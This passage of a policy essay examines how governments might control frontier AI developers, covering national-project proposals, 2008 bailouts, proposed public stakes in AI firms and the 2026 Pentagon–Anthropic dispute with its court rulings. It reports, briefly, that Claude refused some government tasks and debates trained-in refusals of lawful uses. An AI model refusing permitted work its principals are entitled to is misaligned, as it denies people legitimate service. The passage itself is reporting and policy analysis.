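One proposed safeguard resembles the Commission of 1946. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could approve or block the training of new models. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders regularly, whenever computing power increased by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Both staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US intelligence system that cut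 the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a slower route, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It has five phases:

1. The partners agree on a pilot project.
2. They run the pilot.
3. They increase investment gradually, using what they learned from it.
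4. They fold in the remaining AI projects.
5. They reach agreements with adversaries.

Companies would have a reason to join the partnership, because participation would give them access to the advanced chips they need. Belfield also describes a separate path for domestic regulation, in which companies first have to tell the government about large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually may need permission to train or release a model. Together, the partnership and these rules would bring AI companies under binding oversight, then give the state the final say, and then lead to a form of transfer, the same order as in the English East India Company's case. Belfield expects the institutions to take "years or decades" to build, which is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's dates.

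### Objections to a single project

A single project would have less competition. A bad technical choice does limited damage when one of several companies makes it, but a national project could commit the whole country to it. The Manhattan Project guarded against this by funding rival methods at different institutions, and Gosling describes keen competition among them. In November 1942, however, its leaders cancelled the centrifuge, which kept breaking down in trials, though centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium. The decision was reasonable given the need for a bomb within about three years, but the 1946 act then left outsiders little room to pursue what the government had dropped.

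Aschenbrenner replies that private companies would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing built bombers for the military and then used what it had learned to build the 707 airliner. The comparison works less well for AI, because a government can restrict bombers while letting a company sell airliners, whereas the same AI model can write software for a bank and find ways to break into the bank's systems.

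Critics also fear that a state project would concentrate too much power. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a US national project with other paths, including continued private development under light regulation and an internationally agreed halt. They rate the risks as follows, with "lock-in" meaning that harmful conditions, such as an authoritarian regime, become permanent.

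| Path | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and their institute has long argued that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. Still, the table shows that they expect a national project to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals but increase the danger from the government that owned the models and from its rivals.

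Aschenbrenner answers that the US military could already seize power, and that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained it. He would rather trust these institutions than a chief executive. But he also argues that an executive could one day stage a coup without his employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would apply to a president whose AI systems did the work of officers and officials. A government project would therefore need new checks.

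Secrecy would make those checks harder to apply. Aschenbrenner writes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the leaders of an AI project. He is right about Truman, vice president in early 1945, but Gosling records that an earlier vice president, Henry Wallace, attended a briefing in October 1941. Congress took control of the bomb from the army within a year of the war's end, but it could hardly have done so while most of its members did not know that the bomb existed.

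A national project might also provoke other states to race or to attack it. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science for Roosevelt, feared in 1944 that leaving the Soviet Union out of atomic arrangements would start an arms race. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, but would give up its own bombs only in stages, as controls took effect. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first and refused to negotiate while only the United States had it, and the plan failed. Aschenbrenner hopes to avoid this by offering other countries a share of AI's peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects. Belfield's partnership includes allies from the start but leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase. By then, adversaries might see the partnership much as the Soviet Union saw the American proposal.

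### What carries over from the atomic case

Secrecy worked imperfectly even in the 1940s. In 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant expected other countries to catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, even though the American project had been secret from its early stages. AI developers, by contrast, have published many of their methods and sell access to their models. Grogan argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025 using techniques documented in public reports, at a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure probably leaves out much of DeepSeek's research spending, but a rival that can learn from published work has less need to steal secrets. A government could still protect the weights of new models and its latest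 unpublished methods.

AI resembles atomic energy more closely in its reliance on scarce inputs. Belfield calculates that each type of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which limits nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. Large data centres are also hard to hide. A government could license chips, much as the United States licensed uranium under the 1946 act, and refuse them to companies outside its project.

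But that act applied to a material that hardly anyone outside the government owned, whereas companies already own huge numbers of advanced chips. A ban on possessing them would mean taking property from some of the largest companies in the world. Belfield also admits that the plan would be much less effective if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed, or if companies learned to train models across many scattered sites.

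The wartime budget is the part of the atomic precedent that applies least to AI. In 1942 no private investor was likely to pay for four untested ways of making bomb material, and even DuPont expected the one it was offered to fail. The state gained control partly because it was the only institution willing to pay. AI developers have no shortage of investors. Aschenbrenner values a $6,000 research grant from 1940 at about $135,000 today, and at that rate the Manhattan Project's $2 billion would come to about $45 billion. Grogan reports that investors valued Anthropic alone at $380 billion in February 2026, and that Amazon estimated its stake in the company at $60.6 billion. Grogan considers such valuations inflated, but owners would still cite them when claiming compensation.

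A government that took over computing resources instead of buying the companies could avoid most of the purchase price. It would still have to pay for the contracts, find people to run the project, and persuade researchers not to resign. Starting from nothing would be harder still. The first atomic test came about 31 months after Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double seven or eight times in that period, so a new state project would start well behind the private companies. That is probably why Aschenbrenner, Hastings-Woodhouse and Belfield all rely on existing companies or their computing resources, and why the atomic monopoly is a better guide to how a state might control chips than to how it might acquire an AI industry.

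## Bailouts and government stakes as routes to control

The US government gained control of atomic energy partly because nobody else would pay for it. In September 2008 it gained control of two mortgage companies and an insurer for much the same reason. Private investors would no longer supply the money these companies needed, so the government could set the terms.

### The takeovers of 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from banks, which frees the banks to make new ones. Both have private shareholders but operate under charters from Congress. By 2008 they owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of US mortgages and had very little capital to absorb losses. House prices were falling, and in July the two companies' shares collapsed.

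Congress passed a rescue law, which President George W. Bush signed on 30 July. The law created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and let it put either company into conservatorship. In conservatorship, a government agency runs a troubled company without formally owning all of it. On 7 September, less than six weeks later, the agency announced that it had taken over both companies.

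As conservator, the agency took over all the powers of the directors, officers and shareholders. It replaced both chief executives and stopped the dividends. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion. In return it received preferred shares paying 10 per cent a year, and warrants to buy 79.9 per cent of the ordinary shares for almost nothing.

Shareholders could still sell their shares, but they lost their votes and their income. The agency's control came from the 2008 law, not from the warrants. In 2012, as the companies returned to profit, the agency and the Treasury changed the terms so that the Treasury would receive nearly all of those profits. Shareholders sued, and in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the law let the agency put the public's interests ahead of the companies'.

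Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, presented the 2008 takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a pause while Congress decided what to do with them. Congress never decided, and both companies were still in conservatorship at the end of 2025, more than 17 years later. A government can end a conservatorship only if it has something to replace it with, and by then much of the mortgage market relied on federal backing.

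The insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage investments. On 15 September 2008 rating agencies downgraded it, and its contracts then required it to hand over collateral it did not have. Private banks would not lend it enough. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion under an emergency power dating from 1932. AIG pledged its assets as security, accepted a new chief executive and gave the government about 79.9 per cent of the company.

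The government put its AIG shares in a trust, and three trustees voted them on the Treasury's behalf. Further support raised the stake to 92 per cent, but the Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012. The government made about $23 billion on the whole rescue. A federal court ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no right to demand shares in return for a loan. The court awarded the old shareholders nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later threw out the case.

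### A tenth of Intel

The government has since bought into companies that were in far less trouble. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* uses a count from the Cato Institute, a think tank. Congress had authorised the bank rescues of 2008, but Cato analyst Tad DeHaven says the administration acquired these stakes without congressional approval.

Most of the money went into the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. By Trump's account, he suggested days later that Intel give the government 10 per cent of its shares, and Tan agreed. The government paid $8.9 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), $5.7 billion of this was grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law subsidising chip factories.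 The other $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure chips.

The government received few rights with its shares. It has no seat on Intel's board and no special access to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business, which discourages Intel from selling the part of the company the government cares about most.

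The government has more power over US Steel with one share than over Intel with hundreds of millions. It took this "golden share" when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, and it lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters.

### Proposals for AI companies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested a public stake in AI companies to Trump in early 2025, according to The Statesman's *Why the US government could soon own stock*. The idea attracted little attention until Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much larger version on 2 June 2026. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares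 and use them to give Americans votes, board seats and dividends.

On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had warned that morning that nationalization would speed up an ongoing fusion of corporations and government.

Altman's own proposal became public in July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, citing the Financial Times, reports that he wanted every leading US developer to put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund. He modelled it on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. Google, Meta and Anthropic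 had given no sign that they would take part. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

Axios also points out that the Intel deal drew on the CHIPS Act, while a stake in the AI companies would probably need a new act of Congress. Sanders's bill would have to pass Congress in any case, because only Congress can create a tax.

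By autumn, these ideas had not led to an agreement. Sen reports in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia* that in October Trump was open to Intel-style deals with OpenAI and Anthropic but ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies. In late November, Trump said he had also thought about a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but had not raised it with the company.

Anthropic announced a private alternative in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The company commits 5 per cent of its shares to a fund for public purposes, subject to stockholders' approval, and lets its board add 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic will own the fund, so the government gets neither income nor votes. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused the company of courting public favour "while still holding control" (Associated Press, *Ahead of massive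 IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Boston 25 News).

### What 5, 50 and 79.9 per cent would allow

A company's managers normally hold release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom the company makes an AI model available. A share can carry a claim on income and a vote, but not this authority. Shareholders can influence release decisions only by electing directors, who can replace the managers. In a company with one vote per share, the three percentages would work roughly as follows.

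| Stake | Income | Votes | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | A twentieth of dividends and gains | Too few to decide anything alone | None, unless a contract adds it |
| 50 per cent | Half | Enough to block a proposal, one short of a majority | Through board seats, with some allies |
| 79.9 per cent | Four-fifths | Enough to elect the board | Through the board, after replacing directors or managers |

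Few AI companies are that simple. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public, reports that seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single share. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. If all other shares carried equal votes, a government with 5 per cent of them would have about 2.5 per cent of the votes. With half it would have about 25 per cent, and with 79.9 per cent about 40, so the founders could still outvote it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely.

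These figures assume that the government passively buys ordinary shares. A rescuer could insist on a different share structure before lending, and Congress could impose one. But if the government has enough leverage to rewrite the company's voting rules, it could ask for a veto over releases without buying shares, as it did for decisions about US Steel's plants. It may not even need a formal veto. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, though the government owned none of the company.

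The income is also less certain than the proposals imply. Sanders's office valued his fund at $7 trillion and promised every American $1,000 a year, which would cost about $340 billion annually. Anthropic does not expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future. If other AI companies also reinvest their earnings, the fund would have to sell shares to pay people, and each sale would reduce the votes that Sanders wants the public to have.

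If the government wanted only income, taxes would be simpler than a stake. *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxing AI firms to fund a basic income. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, so it gains more from a profitable company in tax than it would from a 5 per cent stake.

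### The East India Company objection

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, opposes both Trump's stakes and Sanders's fund. CEI's *America Doesn't Need a New East India Company* (2026) borrows its argument from Adam Smith, who thought a company could not be a good merchant and a good ruler at once. CEI thinks a government confuses its roles in a similar way when it regulates, funds and partly owns the same business. Officials might favour that business in contracts, antitrust cases or export licences, and its rivals would spend more time on politics and less on customers.

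CEI disputes that the government's Intel stake is passive. Managers want to please their largest shareholders and their regulators, so when the government is both, officials hardly need written rights to influence the company. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, agreed to the stake days after the president demanded his resignation, which supports this argument. A later administration could also use the shares more aggressively.

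The English company's history supports part of the objection, because the state's share of the Bengal revenue gave ministers a reason to leave the company alone. A government with shares in AI developers might likewise hesitate to block a profitable release. If households held the shares in personal accounts, as in some versions of the plan, voters would see their savings fall whenever the government blocked one.

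But the East India Company conquered Bengal without the British state owning any of its shares. The abuses that Smith condemned came from a private company exercising public power when no one could overrule it. Parliament's loan of 1773 involved the state further in the company's business, as CEI complains, but it also gave ministers their first real chance to impose conditions. On this view, the danger in AI is that a few companies will make decisions of public importance alone, and staying out of their finances does not reduce that danger.

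Defenders of public ownership can also design the fund to reduce the conflict of interest. Altman's plan would take the same percentage from every leading developer, which would remove the government's reason to favour one over another, though not its reason to favour the industry as a whole. Independent trustees could vote the shares, as they did at AIG. That would weaken the government's control over the companies, so it suits people who want the public to share in the profits better than those who want the state in charge.

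CEI prefers a division of labour in which governments make general rules and companies compete under them. This arrangement has the clearest lines of responsibility, but it works only if legislators make the rules. Parliament's record between crises suggests that they often do not, and a stake might then be the only influence the state has.

### Would a fast-growing company ever need a rescue?

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue for waiting until the companies fail. They write that frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, while free Chinese and open-source models are only a few months behind. If investors conclude that this business cannot make money, Schneier and Sanders want Congress to take over both companies and split them. Research would go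 to public institutions like the national laboratories, and publicly regulated utilities would run the computers. Former investors would get no generous settlement, and researchers' pay would fall to civil service levels.

The essay appeared in August 2026, after technology shares had fallen. But in November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from investors in the largest public share offering on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is nearly as much as the Federal Reserve's first loan to AIG, without adjusting for inflation. About $79.4 billion went to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and it sold another $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other firms. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion before the sale.

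The business was also growing quickly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, about 14 times the figure a year earlier, and the company's first quarterly operating profit, close to $1 billion. The net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Investors held notes they could exchange for shares, so the notes rose in value as the company did, and under accounting rules the company had to record that rise as a loss.

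Anthropic's weak point is its purchase commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts its commitments to cloud companies at $475 billion or more, or up to $750 billion including chip leases. Estimates differ because the company redacted the total from its prospectus and because some deals set a maximum and others a fixed sum. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, taken from an earlier confidential draft. Anthropic would have to pay about 80 per cent of that, or roughly $415 billion, even if it did not use the computers.

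Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments. Many pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted services left to deliver. A company with fixed bills and uncertain sales can run out of cash while its assets are still valuable, as the VOC did when its fleets could not get home.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), or $68 billion a year at that pace. Revenue would have to rise by about half to cover those five contracts. It rose by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters,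 so it could reach that level within months. If it stayed at the third-quarter pace instead, the gap would be $35 billion a year before salaries and every other cost. Anthropic's cash could cover that gap for several years, so the company would probably need a rescue only if revenue fell and investors lost confidence.

Other developers may be closer to needing help. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI projections of a $14 billion loss for 2026, and reports that xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on half that much revenue. OpenAI has postponed its own share sale to 2027. In 2025 Altman said OpenAI had talked to the government about federal loan guarantees to speed up the building of chip factories. A guarantee costs the state nothing unless the borrower defaults, but it gives officials a reason to inspect the borrower's accounts from the start.

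A failing developer might not come under government control. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so they would lose both their investment and a customer if it collapsed. They could renegotiate its contracts or buy it, which AIG's banks were unwilling to do in 2008. A government that wanted control would have to offer better terms than these companies, or use antitrust law to keep them out.

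The government would also have to decide quickly what to do with the company. Fannie Mae's mortgages kept bringing in payments for years while Congress argued about its future. If Schneier and Sanders are right that a frontier model loses its value within months, a government that kept an AI developer in conservatorship without paying for new models would soon control little more than the developer's computing contracts and debts.

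## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic stop limiting what the military could do with its Claude models. Anthropic did not need a rescue at the time. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to force it to comply. When Anthropic still refused, the government cut it off from defence work instead. This was the first open test of whether the US government could force a frontier AI developer to supply its models on the government's terms.

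### The disagreement over lawful use

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human involvement. Only the contract imposed these limits. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

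In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. He also thought AI had made possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote the existing rules, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

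The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding such questions at all. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a statement carried by the radio station WFMD that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. Thayer (2026) argues the department's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. Thayer writes that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a military cannot plan properly if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful operations.

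According to Parnell, the Pentagon did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, so the dispute was mainly about who had the final say. Both sides had some reason for caution. Anthropic had to consider that a later administration might interpret the law more permissively, and the Pentagon would not want to find out during a war how a supplier interpreted its contract.

### From ultimatum to exclusion

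Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

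On Thursday Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump wrote on social media that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by then, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Hegseth also set a six-month transition period, during which Anthropic would continue to serve the military.

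### What the Defense Production Act could have required

Congress has extended the DPA many times since 1950. At the time of Hegseth's threat it was due to expire in September 2026. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had relied on Title VII of the act, which lets the government collect information from companies. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which gives the president three stronger powers:

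- With a priority order, he can make a company fill a defence order before its other orders.
- He can require a company to accept and perform a contract if he finds it capable of doing so.
- He can allocate materials, services and facilities, on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence.

Title II of the original act also let the president requisition property for defence in return for compensation. Truman did not use it for the steel mills in 1952, and Congress let it lapse the following year. A president can therefore no longer use the DPA to seize a company's model weights, and would instead have to order the company to supply a service.

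Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, wrote *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* the day after the meeting. In it, he examines the demands Hegseth might have made. He filed a brief supporting Anthropic the following month, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but in his analysis he gives the government's arguments a good deal of credit.

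A priority order would have been the easiest to defend, since federal agencies routinely use such orders, including for software. But it would only have put the Pentagon ahead of Anthropic's other customers for the same product, and would not by itself have changed the terms.

The Pentagon's most likely demand was for the existing model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this was the same product, with the same weights, and that its power to allocate services let it set the terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold Claude to nobody without usage limits, so the Pentagon was asking for a new product. Commerce Department rules would help the company somewhat, because they normally let a business reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms. The department can direct otherwise, however. Rozenshtein thinks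 the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, but agrees with another analyst, Charlie Bullock, that neither side has "a slam dunk".

An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would have been much harder to justify. A retrained model looks more like a new product, and the act does not clearly authorize a president to make a company create one. Some agencies have claimed that power, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have had to grant it explicitly. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. But the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, which might cover retraining.

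The nearest precedent for a retraining order is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, because the FBI was relying on a law that only fills gaps in court procedure. But a retraining order would also raise a free speech question. Courts have not settled whether a company's training decisions count as expression. If they do, the government might be forcing the company to express values it rejects.

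If Hegseth had issued an order, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and asked a judge within days to suspend the order. The Pentagon might have gained little from a retraining order even if it had won in court, because it would have needed good work from researchers who objected to the task.

Rozenshtein suggests that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. The threat did not change it, and carrying it out would have hurt the administration politically. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support. The act was due to expire that September, so the administration had some reason to care about that support.

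### Two designations and two rulings

The government designated Anthropic under section 3252 of the US military code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. Hegseth had made a formal determination under the 2018 act on 3 March. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Pentagon then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

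On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures in her case until she could rule on them. But on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the 2018-act designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict.

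Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, went against the government on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after they had taken two of the three measures that Anthropic was challenging. Officials had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only their claim that they could not trust Anthropic.

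The Pentagon's conduct weakened that claim. Immediately after the measures, it was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing sensitive uses of Anthropic's newer Mythos model. Lin also held that section 3252 covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which does not describe a supplier openly enforcing its contract. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other suppliers.

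On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating it, even without bad intent. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

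The judges also had to decide how much control Anthropic kept over a model it had delivered. Lin had found that Anthropic could not alter Claude inside the government's secure systems, and the government had stopped claiming otherwise. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority considered it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, denying that the act covers "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

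| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |
| Position in late 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing |

The two laws define the risk differently, so both courts could be right about the statutes. Their constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because the D.C. Circuit rejected free speech and due process claims much like those Lin accepted.

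The majority's reading of "manipulate" could also cover every other leading developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now be used against American companies whose restrictions get in the government's way.

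Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare. The court had apparently not decided by early December, so the Pentagon's ban remained in force.

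### A risk and a "national champion"

On 15 November, while the designation stood, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to promote Anthropic abroad as one of more than two dozen AI "national champions", along with OpenAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* lists possible benefits including faster export licences, help with overseas operations and access to federal financing. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*.

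The Commerce Department then selected 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms, for government help in selling American AI to foreign buyers. Selection does not come with an export contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*.

Even if Anthropic ends up in none of these groups, the reported plan fits poorly with the designation. A government can dislike a supplier's terms and still want it to outsell Chinese rivals, but it is harder to explain why officials would help foreign governments buy models from a company they considered likely to manipulate its products.

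### A penalty without control

Hegseth gave Anthropic a three-day ultimatum and issued his formal determination a week after the meeting. The first final ruling took six months, and the litigation was still open after nine. If AI time horizons double every four months, they doubled about twice while the courts considered the dispute over contract terms.

The government also failed to get what it had asked for, because Anthropic kept its two restrictions. The Pentagon began removing a product that Hegseth had praised, and the designation gave officials no power to overrule Anthropic's decisions about its models. Absorption tightens the tie between state and company, as Parliament's loan to the East India Company did in 1773, but exclusion from contracts is a penalty that loosens it.

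The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it had alternatives. Rozenshtein notes reports that other leading developers had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had done so for classified work. Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract, which was tiny compared with its revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026.

Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and defence contractors was far more dangerous to the company. Amazon and Google, both defence contractors, sell Anthropic much of its computing power. If the ban had held, they might have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Few companies could resist a government that could cut off their computing power, so such a ban might have given officials the final say in practice without any law granting it. Lin struck down the ban, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling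 covers only the narrower exclusion from defence work.

That narrower exclusion may still influence other developers. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A developer that relied more on defence income, or had less funding, might give in sooner. But the Pentagon would gain influence mainly over the models it buys. The government used other powers to affect who else could have a model, such as the export limits on Anthropic's Fable 5 that it lifted on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

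## Government influence over the release of AI models, 2023 to 2026

British ministers began by reading the East India Company's letters and 11 years later were rewriting them. The US government's approach to the release of AI models has been less orderly. Between October 2023 and December 2026 it imposed a reporting duty and then dropped it, asked companies for early access to new models, and forced one model offline for more than two weeks. Congress passed no law giving federal officials a say in any release.

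### A reporting duty that lasted 15 months

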